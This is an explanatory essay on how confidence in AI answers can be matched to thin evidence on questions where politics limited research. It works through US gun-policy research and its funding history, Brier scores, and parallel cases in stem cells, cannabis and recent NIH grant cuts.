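# Calibrating AI answers on empirical questions where research was politically constrained

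## What calibration means when the evidence is thin

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 70% confidence to many claims, about 70% of them prove true. Meteorologists were scoring forecasts with calibration in mind by 1950, and researchers now test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in a similar way.

Calibration gets harder where good studies are few, and politics is sometimes part of why they are few. A politically constrained field is one where laws, funding decisions, data restrictions or professional pressure kept down the amount or range of research. Research on firearms in the United States is a prominent case. For nearly a quarter of a century almost no federal money was available for it, "for political reasons", as the behavioural scientist Andrew Morral wrote in RAND's *The Gun Laws That Work, and the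 Gun Laws That Don't* (2022). (The best-known of those reasons is a 1996 budget provision called the Dickey Amendment.)

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether red-flag laws reduce gun deaths. These laws, formally called extreme-risk protection order laws, let a court temporarily remove guns from a person at high risk of harming themselves or others. Two easy answers are bad for different reasons: "There is no evidence that they work" and "Experts know they work, but politicians blocked the research."

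### Two poor replies

It is false to say "there is no evidence" on red-flag laws, at least for suicide. RAND (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, has just finished a ten-year review of gun-policy research, whose last edition draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. The Trace (2024) reported that by 2024 the reviewers had found limited evidence that these laws reduce firearm suicides and suicides overall, but too little research to say much about mass shootings or firearm homicides. "Limited" is the weakest of RAND's three positive labels, but it still means that some evidence exists.

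Newer work supports the same conclusion. UCLA Luskin's *Laws to keep guns away from distressed individuals reduce suicides* (2026) describes how researchers compared four states that passed such laws with eight that did not. They estimated that the laws reduced firearm suicides by 3.79 per 100,000 people, preventing 675 suicides. That is a very large effect, given a national firearm suicide rate of around eight per 100,000, so it would be wise to wait for another team to reproduce it before relying on the exact figure.

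A real argument similar to the "no evidence" reply appears in AmmoLand's *Extreme-Risk Protection Orders Fail To Deliver* (2024), an article on a pro-gun news site. The article supports its headline with RAND's grade of "inconclusive" for the laws' effect on homicides and the fact that only one study of accidental shootings met RAND's standards. Neither shows that the laws fail. "Inconclusive" means that the studies do not settle the question, and a law that saves many lives could get that grade as easily as a useless one.

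The claim that "experts know they work" overlooks the disagreement among experts who are sure of their views. RAND researchers surveyed 173 gun-policy experts in 2016 and 2020 and found two camps, according to *In Search of Common Ground*. Both camps most wanted to reduce firearm homicides and firearm suicides, but they disagreed about which laws would do it. *Survey of gun policy experts finds wide disagreement remains* (2021) attributes their different ratings of the laws almost entirely to different estimates of the laws' effects.

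Someone who answers "it works, they just wouldn't let anyone prove it" is partly right about the politics, as the funding history shows. But a study that nobody ran has no result, so "it works" is only the finding this person expected. An opponent could just as easily assume the opposite.

People can also overclaim without mentioning blocked research. *339 gun deaths from mass public shootings*, by the gun-control group Everytown, states that keeping the federal ban on assault weapons and high-capacity magazines "would have prevented" those 339 deaths. The number comes from one statistical analysis. Morral, who reviewed this literature for a living, told CBS News that there is "some limited evidence that they might reduce" mass shootings or the deaths in them. Calibration is about the difference between "would have prevented" and "might reduce", and it helps to put numbers on that difference.

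### Ten forecasts and a score

If a model assigns 70% confidence to each of ten claims and seven prove true, its confidence matched the results. Philosophers call the requirement for such a match the calibration norm. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) states it as the requirement that degrees of belief should correspond to actual frequencies. The norm applies to a collection of answers, so nobody can tell from a single "70%" whether it was calibrated.

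Ten claims are too few for a serious test of calibration, which needs hundreds. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is 70% confident in each of ten claims would get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time, and would get fewer than six or more than eight right about 30% of the time.

The standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which averages their squared errors. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its modern form, the score is the mean of (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

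For the ten claims at 70%, each of the seven true ones adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each of the three false ones adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The total is 2.1 and the mean 0.21. Here is how other levels of confidence would have scored on the same ten claims:

| Probability stated for every claim | Brier score when seven of ten prove true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

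Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, because the error is 0.5 each time and 0.5² is 0.25. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* calls someone who does this a "perpetual fence-sitter". This score is a useful benchmark when evidence is thin and answering 50% is so tempting. The forecaster who said 90% did no better than this, despite being on the right side of seven claims out of ten, and the one who said 100% did worse.

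Calibration alone isn't enough, though. Brier's own example was a set of ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated on that set, and no help at all in deciding when to carry an umbrella. That constant forecast scores 0.21. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, because the forecaster could partly tell the wet occasions from the dry ones. (Brier's paper gives 0.42 and 0.19. He added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles everything.)

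Language models can be badly calibrated. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a sample of school-level maths word problems with no supporting material. Its average stated confidence was 92%, but it got only 24% of them right. Newer models rarely miss problems that easy. However, the researchers could detect the overconfidence because the maths problems had an answer key, which doesn't exist for the effects of most gun laws.

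### What more research could settle, and what it couldn't

A little algebra on the Brier score separates two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose claims of some type come true with chance q, and a forecaster states p for each. The score to expect is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for not knowing the true chance, and research can shrink it. The term q(1 − q) comes from chance itself and remains even when the forecaster knows q exactly. If the chance of rain really is 30%, and no evidence available today would change that figure, the best possible forecast has an expected score of 0.21.

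Whether uncertainty comes mostly from chance or from ignorance depends on how the question is worded. The answer to "Will firearm suicides in Colorado fall next year?" depends a lot on chance, so even someone who knew the exact effect of every law in Colorado could get it wrong. "Did red-flag laws lower firearm suicides in the states that passed them?" already has an answer, and all the doubt about it comes from ignorance. Confusing chance with ignorance could lead a model from "next year's figure is unpredictable" to "nobody can know whether the law works", which doesn't follow.

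More funding might not have answered the second question. Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, list obstacles that have nothing to do with Congress. Researchers typically have only 50 states to compare, and many of the outcomes they study, such as mass shootings, are statistically rare. States also tend to pass several related laws close together, which makes it hard to attribute a change in outcomes to any one of them. Under these conditions, a statistical test can miss a real effect, exaggerate the effects it does detect, or get the direction wrong.

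Better funding would pay for better data and more careful designs, and perhaps for studies that follow individuals instead of comparing states. But studies that compare states would still have only fifty to compare. So part of the uncertainty about gun laws is removable in principle but hard to remove in practice, and an AI answer that attributes all of it to politics is overstated.

### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

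The "no evidence" reply also reflects a confusion statisticians have complained about for decades. Researchers conventionally call a result "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. When a result misses that threshold, people often report that the treatment made no difference. Altman and Bland (1995) objected in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* that such results usually show only an absence of evidence of a difference.

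Their example was a trial comparing two treatments for internal bleeding, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. A calculation had called for 1,800 patients, but the trial had 100, which left only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result even if the treatments differed enough to matter. The result was not significant, and the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

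That trial had a 95% chance of giving a non-significant result if the difference was real, and the same chance if there was no difference, because the test used a 5% threshold. The result was equally likely either way, so it shouldn't have changed anyone's opinion.

If a trial has a 90% chance of detecting a difference (its statistical power), a non-significant result would turn up 10% of the time if the difference existed and 95% of the time if it didn't. That is a ratio (later called a Bayes factor) of more than nine to one, so a non-significant result from that trial would be real evidence that there was no difference.

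Researchers can also miss a real effect for years when their studies are small. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs, mostly streptokinase, that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five trials had statistically significant results, so counting each trial as a vote would have given a tally of 19 to 5 against the drugs. When researchers pooled the trials, they found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

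*Extreme risk protection order policies and suicide risk among handgun owners*, a working paper on California's red-flag law, uses records of more than 38 million registered voters. The estimated effect is 4.2 fewer suicides per 100,000 handgun owners, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.7 fewer to 1.25 more. Most of the interval is on the side of fewer deaths, and the data are compatible with a benefit more than twice the central estimate, so it would be a mistake to read the paper as finding no effect just because the interval includes zero.

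Missing the 5% threshold isn't enough to support a claim that the law has no effect worth mentioning. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, describes ways to support such a claim. The simplest is to choose the smallest effect that would matter, say two suicides per 100,000 handgun owners, and check whether the whole confidence interval fits between two fewer and two more. California's interval extends well beyond that range.

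### Three things an answer can report

A good answer to the person asking about red-flag laws could give a probability that the claim is true, for instance 75% that these laws lower firearm suicides (an invented figure). It could also describe the strength of the studies, as RAND does with grades such as "limited", and explain why there are few studies.

People often confuse the probability that a law works, the strength of the evidence, and the reason the evidence is weak, but these can vary separately. Morral told CBS News that a ban on high-capacity magazines seems likely to reduce how many bullets someone can fire in a short time. A person could find that persuasive and put a fairly high probability on the ban saving lives, while agreeing that the studies are weak. Excellent studies could also find that a law's effect is very near zero, in which case the probability that it reduces deaths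 at all might be around 50%. The same few weak studies can result from either a hostile Congress or a shortage of states to compare.

A language model's words may also not match its confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted that sentence. They then compared these estimates with the hedges the model used, such as "I think" or "it is likely that". Hedges matched confidence fairly well within one kind of task, but less well across tasks. For GPT-5, the average error in predicting confidence from the hedge rose from 0.11 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reader who learns how much confidence "probably" conveys in a model's trivia answers can't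 safely assume it conveys the same confidence in its answers about gun laws.

A developer who wants a model to take politics into account can adjust at least two separate things, the probability and the wording. Suppose two questions each have only a handful of weak studies, one because legislators discouraged the research and the other because the subject was hard to study. What Congress chose to fund doesn't change a red-flag law's effect on suicide rates. But legislators and funders can influence which studies get done, in which case the few that exist may be a slanted sample of what researchers would otherwise have found. The developer has to decide whether the reason for an evidence gap should change how confident the model is, how it words the answer, or both.

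## The firearms case: what was restricted and what is missing

In 1996 Congress added a sentence to the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, forbidding it to use injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, introduced this restriction, known as the Dickey Amendment, with the backing of the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. Congress has kept some version of it ever since. Also in 1996, Congress took away $2.6 million from the CDC, which, according to RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science*, was what the agency's injury centre had been spending on gun violence research.

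The amendment does not mention research, and the CDC kept funding some gun studies for a short while, as Greenberg (2018) reported in *Spending bill’s gun research line*, a PolitiFact article. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the injury centre at the time, told Greenberg that the amendment was a compromise that gave nervous lawmakers political cover to keep funding injury prevention in general. Rosenberg also took it as a warning: "If you do research on guns, we can make your life miserable." He lost his job in 1999, and funding for gun research plummeted. By 2011, similar wording also covered the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, as *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* (Betz, Ranney and Wintemute, 2016) recounts.

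### Data that researchers lost

Congress restricted data as well as money. When police recover a gun at a crime scene, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives can trace it from the manufacturer through the dealer to its first buyer. Since 2003, provisions that Congress attaches to the bureau's budget, called the Tiahrt Amendments, have kept most researchers from seeing the detailed trace records. The bureau publishes totals instead, which RAND considers too coarse for many important questions.

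Before 2003, researchers with fuller access to trace data used them to study how criminals get guns and how guns move between states with strict and lax laws. They could also study which kinds of sales tend to end with the gun in the possession of someone who may not legally own it. Trace data have serious flaws, as RAND acknowledges, but so do most data in this field.

About two decades ago the CDC also stopped collecting state figures on gun ownership through its Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a large health survey. No regular series on ownership by state has replaced them. Suppose a state starts requiring permits to buy handguns, on the theory that fewer people will own guns and so fewer will die. A researcher would want to check whether ownership fell first and deaths fell afterwards. Without ownership figures, the researcher sees only the deaths and has to guess whether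 the law worked as its supporters expected or something else changed.

### The money comes back, then stalls

In January 2013, after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, President Obama issued a memorandum directing the CDC and its sister agencies to study the causes of gun violence, but Congress did not appropriate money for the research. Three years later, Betz and colleagues counted three NIH studies explicitly about firearm injury and nearly $2 million in 2014 awards from the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the Justice Department's research arm.

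In March 2018 Congress included a sentence about gun research in a $1.3 trillion spending package, noting that the health secretary "has stated" that the CDC has the authority to study the causes of gun violence. Stephanie Murphy, the Florida Democrat who had worked to get the sentence included, said it effectively repealed the Dickey Amendment. Greenberg found researchers who disagreed, because the amendment was still law and the new sentence came with no new money. David Hemenway, who directs an injury research centre at Harvard, predicted that in a year there would still be very little funding and the issue would no longer have the public's attention.

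In December 2019, Congress appropriated $25 million for gun violence prevention research, the first money specifically for this purpose since 1996. It continued to fund the research, and RAND puts the total from 2019 to 2024 at about $150 million.

From about March 2025, the CDC, the NIH and the NIJ cancelled millions of dollars of research they had already funded, on many subjects. They also withdrew planned calls for proposals on firearm violence and cancelled or postponed reviews of firearm grants. The CDC's Division of Violence Prevention lost about three-quarters of its staff in April 2025, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Gun violence prevention efforts and research the Trump admin has targeted*. The same article describes more than $150 million in cancelled Justice Department grants, but those cuts fell mainly on community programmes, so the figure shouldn't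 be counted as lost research. As of January 2026, none of the three agencies had issued a new call for proposals for firearm violence research, even though Congress had appropriated money for it.

Congress is divided over funding firearm research. According to *House Republicans defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2025), by the gun-control group GIFFORDS, the House proposed $0 for it in 2026. The final law provided $12.5 million each for the CDC and the NIH, but it also kept the Dickey Amendment, which the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 LHHS Minibus 4 Summary* lists among the law's achievements.

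The House Appropriations Committee tried again to end the funding in its bill for 2027, which it approved by 34 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. The bill would cut about $1 billion from the CDC, mostly from HIV programmes, according to the committee Democrats' *FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Summary*. The CDC's $12.5 million is a small part of that cut.

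According to NACo's *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026), the Senate committee had released drafts of all its own spending bills by mid-November, and the government was funded at 2026 levels until 11 December. So as of early December, the 2027 figure is still undecided.

An AI model's training data mixes text from all of these periods. "The federal government doesn't fund gun research" was close to true in 2005 and false in 2022. In January 2026 it was hard to classify, because Congress was providing the money but the agencies weren't inviting applications. A model that repeats the 2005 claim as current makes a factual error before it estimates any probability.

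### Measuring the shortfall

The best-known estimate of the shortfall is a 2017 paper by Stark and Shah in the medical journal *JAMA*. They compared gun violence with other leading causes of death and found that it had less funding and fewer publications than would be expected from the number of people it kills. RAND cites the paper when it states that from 1996 to 2017 the federal government spent far less on research into gun deaths than into other causes of death.

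But deaths are only a rough guide to how much research a subject needs. A lot of medical funding pays for laboratories and drug trials, which have no equivalent in the study of gun laws, so a budget the size of cancer research's was never the right target. The comparison shows that gun research was neglected relative to the death toll, but it can't show how many useful studies were never done, let alone what they would have found.

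Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020) looked instead for the years in which the trend in publications changed. In *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, they searched a large database for US gun violence papers and calculated their share of all papers in the clinical, life and social sciences. They then fitted a line with up to four bends, placed where they best fit the data.

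The share grew by about 18% a year from 1984 to 1996 and then levelled off. From 2002 to 2011 it fell by about 8% a year, a total drop of more than half. Then it grew by about 20% a year until 2018, more than tripling.

The end of the growth in 1996 is just what someone who blames the Dickey Amendment would predict. Other parts of the pattern fit less well. If the freeze at the health agencies were the whole story, the life sciences should have suffered more than the social sciences, but their share fell by about 5% a year while the social sciences' fell by nearly 10%. (Clinical papers may have dropped faster still between 2004 and 2008, but there were too few of them to be sure.)

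The recovery also began around 2011, eight years before Congress appropriated any dedicated money, so something else must have started it. Chien and colleagues suggest that limited federal funding explains the decline "at least in part", and their data seem to support little more than that.

For the period after the money returned, there are figures by agency. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, matched grants to publications for 2020 to 2022:

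| Agency | Papers per year | Grants per year |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 41.3 | $33.5 million |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 13 | $16.3 million |
| National Institute of Justice | 7.3 | $2.1 million |
| National Science Foundation | 2.5 | $1.0 million |
| Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration | 1 | $0.8 million |

The text of this paper gives the total as $536,600, but its table, which is in units of $100,000, adds up to $53.66 million a year. The larger figure must be right, since the money Congress set aside for this research was already $25 million a year. The total is more than double that, presumably because the agencies also paid for gun studies out of their general budgets and because the researchers defined the field broadly.

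An earlier paper by Lin's team, from 2024, covers the longer period from 1985 to 2022. RAND cites it for the finding that research projects and publications increased along with the new funding. Given what Chien and colleagues found, some of that increase was probably under way before the new funding.

### Was there a ban?

Gun-rights groups often object that nobody ever banned this research, and they are right about the text of the law. Betz and colleagues, three emergency physicians who wanted much more money for the field, reminded readers that "no actual 'ban' exists". Earlier in the same article, they call the amendment a "19-year-old prohibition" on CDC funding, so the confusion is understandable. When a senator asked in 2016, the CDC also replied that it could fund studies of firearm injuries.

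But some of the people who controlled the money described the amendment as a ban themselves. In 2015 the House Republicans' report on the health budget said the provision was there "to prevent any funds provided from being spent on gun research". The report extended this to collecting data that someone might later use to recommend limits on access to guns. As Greenberg points out, this went beyond the amendment's wording, and two years later the committee's report returned to the original text. Still, a CDC official planning a budget in 2015 had good reason to think that a gun study would hurt the agency.

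Hemenway told Greenberg that the CDC's answer to the senator was technically accurate but left out the politics. In his account, the agency knew Congress would summon its officials and threaten its budget if a study it had funded suggested that more guns were bad for public health. If that is correct, the pressure was worse than a shortage of money, because it applied to only one kind of result. But Hemenway's own field lost the funding, and he was describing what officials feared, which is harder to document than a budget figure.

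The amendment is hard to understand without the complaint that the CDC's work in the 1990s was advocacy. Dickey said he intended to keep federal money out of politicised gun-control campaigning. Rosenberg replies that the CDC "had never been in the business of lobbying".

The complaint could be partly right without discrediting the studies, because a researcher can want stricter gun laws and still run a sound study. The way to tell is to check the methods. Dickey came to think his amendment had gone wrong. In a December 2015 open letter to Congress, he wrote that gun research could have continued without infringing on gun owners' rights, just as road safety research had continued without getting rid of cars.

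The gun-rights side also argues that plenty of research went ahead regardless. *The Science of Gun Policy* (2018), by the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, makes this case using RAND's review, for which researchers looked at "thousands of studies". It adds that the NIH spent more than $11 million on projects related to gun violence between 2014 and 2017. It also cites a *Science* article by Philip Cook and John Donohue, two well-known researchers in the field. In NRA-ILA's paraphrase, they acknowledged that the lack of government funding is less of an obstacle than some gun-control supporters claim.

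Research continued, but NRA-ILA reports that only sixty-odd of the thousands of studies remained after RAND set aside those that weren't designed to identify causes and others with methodological problems. The $11 million over four years is around $2.8 million a year, roughly what the CDC's injury centre alone was spending before the 1996 cut, without adjusting for two decades of inflation.

Lin and colleagues note that the NIJ kept funding gun research throughout the freeze, but it tends to fund different topics. In their count of federally funded papers, suicide was the subject of 269 of the 470 supported by health agencies and 4 of the 60 supported by the NIJ. Some of those papers date from after 2019, so the count shows what each agency usually funds more than what happened during the freeze. It still suggests that criminal-justice funding was a poor substitute for CDC funding of research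 on suicide, which accounts for more than half of US gun deaths.

Private and state funders did more to fill the gap. The Joyce Foundation has supported gun violence research for decades. In 2018 the philanthropy Arnold Ventures set up a research fund that later awarded more than $24 million to over 50 studies. California, New Jersey and Washington have also funded research. RAND describes each of these efforts as relatively small, and some major philanthropic funders have reduced their support since the federal cuts of 2025.

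An accurate summary is that the CDC mostly stopped funding gun research because of what Congress had done, but Congress never banned it.

### Money, data and difficulty

The past decade offers a rough test of how much more we would know if Congress had not restricted firearms research at the CDC. Congress has funded research for much of that time, and the number of studies that meet the standards of RAND's review has tripled since its first edition. Yet Murphy and Morral wrote in March 2026 that the evidence for most individual gun policies remains weak or inconsistent across studies. This suggests that lack of money was not the only problem, because tripling the studies should otherwise have settled more.

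The test is imperfect because studies take years to finish and much of the new money went to questions other than the effects of laws. Lin and colleagues found that only 7% of the papers funded by health agencies were quasi-experimental, meaning they used a real-world change, such as a new law, in place of an experiment. Such studies are the main way to find out what a law does. The funding was also modest. A consultancy estimated in 2021 that a full research programme on firearm injuries would cost the federal government about $100 million a year, four times what Congress was providing.

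Not all of the missing data is missing for political reasons, and some of it would cost money to recover. Congress could end the trace-data restrictions at almost no cost by dropping a few lines from a budget bill. Hospital records could help researchers count the people who survive being shot, about 85,000 a year. A federal health agency already holds harmonised records of hospital stays from 36 states and of emergency visits from 31, but researchers have to buy the data for each state and each year separately, so most of them cannot afford a long study of many states.

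The FBI's crime statistics have a different problem. The bureau has been moving police forces to a more detailed reporting system, and the switch has left gaps that researchers will have to work around. Both problems can be explained without reference to the gun lobby.

Even with full funding and open data, researchers would have few states to compare and rare outcomes to count, and states would still pass several laws at a time. If ten states passed a permit law and a safe-storage law in the same session, and gun deaths there fell by 5%, researchers couldn't tell from those states alone how much of the drop each law caused.

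Murphy and Morral explain that states rarely pass identical laws, which makes it hard to decide which ones count as the same. Grouping similar laws gives researchers more states to compare but may mix strong laws with weak ones. Splitting them into narrower types avoids this but leaves very few states in each group.

Many researchers get around this by adding up all of a state's gun laws into a single score. One study that Murphy and Morral list found that having about 27 additional laws was associated with a 24% lower rate of mass shootings. This finding doesn't show which of the 27 laws a state should pass. Such a score also can't separate the effect of the laws from the effect of other ways in which states that pass many gun laws may differ from the rest. Some scores come from advocacy groups and reflect those groups' own priorities. Gun-control organisations award points for the laws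 they expect to reduce violence, while the libertarian Cato Institute scores states on freedom and on costs to gun owners and dealers.

How much each cause matters depends on the question. Political restrictions on trace data are a large part of why it is uncertain whether strict laws in one state push traffickers to buy their guns in another. The main obstacle to learning whether a law prevents mass shootings is that there are few mass shootings to count. A lack of funding probably mattered most for the question of whether doctors can persuade suicidal patients to lock up their guns. Researchers could answer that with an ordinary trial that compares patients instead of states, but trials are expensive. An AI model that attributes every gap in gun research to the Dickey Amendment will be right about only some of these questions.

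### What almost nobody has studied

Many of the subjects with the least evidence in RAND's review matter more to gun owners, although people who say that politics suppressed the evidence on guns usually mean evidence in favour of gun control. RAND names four groups of outcomes on which studies rarely support strong claims about the effects of laws. The middle column below is a judgement about who has the most reason to ask about each group, though people on both sides care about all four.

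| Outcome | Who has most reason to ask | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive gun use | Gun owners and gun-rights groups | 72% of US gun owners name protection as a major reason for owning a gun |
| Hunting and sport shooting | Gun owners, rural communities | About 15 million people hunt with firearms each year, and more than 46 million took part in target shooting in 2021 |
| The gun industry | Manufacturers, dealers and their employees | About $19.6 billion a year in manufacturing revenue, including military sales |
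| Shootings by and of police officers | Police organisations and police-reform groups | Whether a law makes encounters with police more or less dangerous |

With better data, researchers might have learned whether some gun laws leave people less able to defend themselves, as some people fear. RAND worries that the lack of information leaves the public vulnerable to the more alarmist claims from both sides of the gun debate.

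Child-access prevention laws, for example, penalise adults who leave guns where children can reach them. RAND's reviewers consider these laws effective at reducing injuries and deaths. Some gun owners oppose them because a locked gun is slower to reach during a break-in. Researchers have rarely studied that drawback rigorously, so a model could reasonably be confident that the laws prevent injuries and much less confident about how they affect self-defence. If asked whether such a law is worth having, it would need to address both effects and say how confident it is about each.

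## How to tell whether politics caused the gap

A subject can have both a restriction on research and a gap in the evidence without one having caused the other. Congress restricted gun research, yet some questions about gun laws would probably be open anyway, because there are only fifty states to compare. Before an AI model blames politics for thin evidence on any subject, it can run through five checks:

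1. Is there a documented restriction, such as a law, a funding rule or a refusal to share data?
2. Is there less research than on a fair benchmark, meaning a similar subject that nobody restricted?
3. Did the amount of research change when the rule changed?
4. Did researchers study the question in other countries, or with other money?
5. Would an unconstrained field have settled the question by now?

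Without a documented restriction, the claim that politics caused the gap is only a suspicion. The benchmark and the timing help establish whether the restriction reduced research, since work done abroad or with other money may have made up the loss. If researchers would still disagree about the question even with ample funding, politics may have reduced the research without being the reason nobody knows the answer.

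Deaths are a popular but bad benchmark, because US research money doesn't follow them closely. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) ranked ten causes of death by how many people they killed and by how much federal health funding they attracted. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Tobacco killed about 440,000 people in 2017, roughly 30 times as many as sexual behaviour (a category that includes HIV), but it attracted less than a tenth as much money. With mismatches this large, anyone alleging political neglect of a disease can find a better-funded one to compare it with.

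### Stem cells, where the effect was measured

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into almost any type of cell in the body. Researchers destroy embryos to obtain these cells, and Bush objected on moral grounds. Scientists with federal money could use only cell lines that already existed on that date. President Obama lifted the limit on 9 March 2009.

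Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, wanted a benchmark that resembled embryonic stem cell research in everything except the funding restriction. They chose RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. It was also a 1998 breakthrough, scientists considered it about as important, and few laboratories could easily switch between the two fields. The researchers rejected work on adult or animal stem cells as their main benchmark because scientists who lost funding for embryonic work might have moved into it.

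They then counted later papers that cited the founding papers of each field, separating US authors from foreign ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after 2001 foreign papers doubled in both fields, and US papers on RNA interference also doubled, from 50 to 100. If US papers on embryonic stem cells rose only from 50 to 62, they fell 38% short of the 100 expected from the benchmark. A before-and-after count would not have shown the shortfall, because US output rose.

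The real shortfall was 35–40%, but it was concentrated in 2001–2003. US output recovered between 2004 and 2007, led by researchers at elite universities and by those with partners abroad.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect. US scientists contributed 34% of the world's papers on embryonic stem cells up to 2010, the same as their share for RNA interference. This finding is compatible with the other team's because the two teams looked at different periods. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells that Vakili and colleagues found came from the field's first five years, so a bad start would hardly show in the total.

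Money from other sources helps explain the recovery. US states provided $250 million for this research in 2007 alone, and output rose in states that began funding it early and fell in states that never did. Nearly 30% of US papers had foreign co-authors. Tighter restrictions abroad seem to have reduced research more than the US ones did. Ten countries that Vakili and colleagues classed as constrained, including Germany and Japan, produced only 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, compared with 28% of other stem-cell papers.

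If someone asks a model in 2026 why there are still so few treatments based on embryonic stem cells, "Bush blocked the research" is a poor answer, because most of the field recovered long ago. The policy probably delayed US laboratories by a few years and did more lasting harm to work on creating new cell lines, which it directly targeted.

A newer restriction began on 23 January 2026, when NIH (2026) paused its review of new embryonic stem cell lines. Scientists can still use the 503 lines it had already approved. NIH explained that applications had been declining and that newer methods, such as turning adult cells back into stem cells, could replace some embryonic work. Progress Educational Trust reported that in April the International Society for Stem Cell Research urged NIH to lift the pause, warning that it would disrupt clinical research. The pause can't explain the earlier decline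 in applications, and NIH had approved its last new line in December 2023.

### Cannabis

US restrictions on cannabis research are much older. In 1970 Congress put marijuana in Schedule I, the legal category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Scientists needed a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to study it and had to get their marijuana from a single supplier, the University of Mississippi, which had grown the government's research supply since 1968. The DEA invited other growers to apply in 2016 but didn't register any until 2021.

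The restrictions also affected which questions researchers asked about cannabis, so the evidence could tilt towards harms without anyone suppressing a finding. Scientists could get federal money for this research, but much of it came from the National Institute on Drug Abuse, whose job is to study drug problems. The National Academies reported in *The Health Effects of Cannabis and Cannabinoids* (2017) that only 16.5% of the institute's 2015 spending on cannabinoids went to studying their possible medical benefits.

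One delayed study that was eventually completed is the physician Sue Sisley's trial of smoked cannabis for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in 2011, but Sisley's team didn't enrol its first veteran until 2017, partly because of further federal reviews and the wait for marijuana from Mississippi. Colorado paid for most of the work. In the results, published in 2021, none of the three types of cannabis clearly beat the placebo among 80 veterans. The trial was too small and short to settle the question, but anyone who had assumed that the blocked study would favour cannabis would have been wrong.

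Researchers can't study cannabis quite the way Furman and colleagues studied stem cells, because the rules are older than most of the modern field and there is no "before" to compare with. A useful "after" may be starting now. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved FDA-approved marijuana products and state-licensed medical marijuana to the less restrictive Schedule III but left all other marijuana, including recreational marijuana, in Schedule I, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III*.

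A hearing on moving the rest began in June. In September an appeals court refused to halt the rescheduling while opponents challenge it (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*). By 6 November the parties had filed their final briefs and were waiting for the judge's decision (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). The unqualified answer "marijuana is a Schedule I drug" is now out of date for medical products but still right for recreational ones.

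Scientists outside the US did some of the missing research. The British company GW Pharmaceuticals developed a cannabis extract for people with multiple sclerosis, which Canada approved for nerve pain in 2005 and the UK for muscle stiffness in 2010. But trials of a standardised extract provide little evidence about the products sold in American dispensaries, and US researchers generally couldn't give those products to patients in a trial. The restrictions probably caused the largest gap in knowledge about these dispensary products.

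Some uncertainty about the effects of cannabis would remain even if the restrictions on research had been lifted earlier, because patients can often tell whether they have had cannabis or a placebo. This makes it hard to separate the drug's effect from their expectations.

### The NIH cuts of 2025 and 2026

The recent cancellations of NIH grants are among the best-documented restrictions on research. *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports 1,392 terminated grants as of 10 April 2026, with $539 million unspent. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a Supreme Court dissent that the agency had ended fewer than six grants midstream from 2012 to January 2025.

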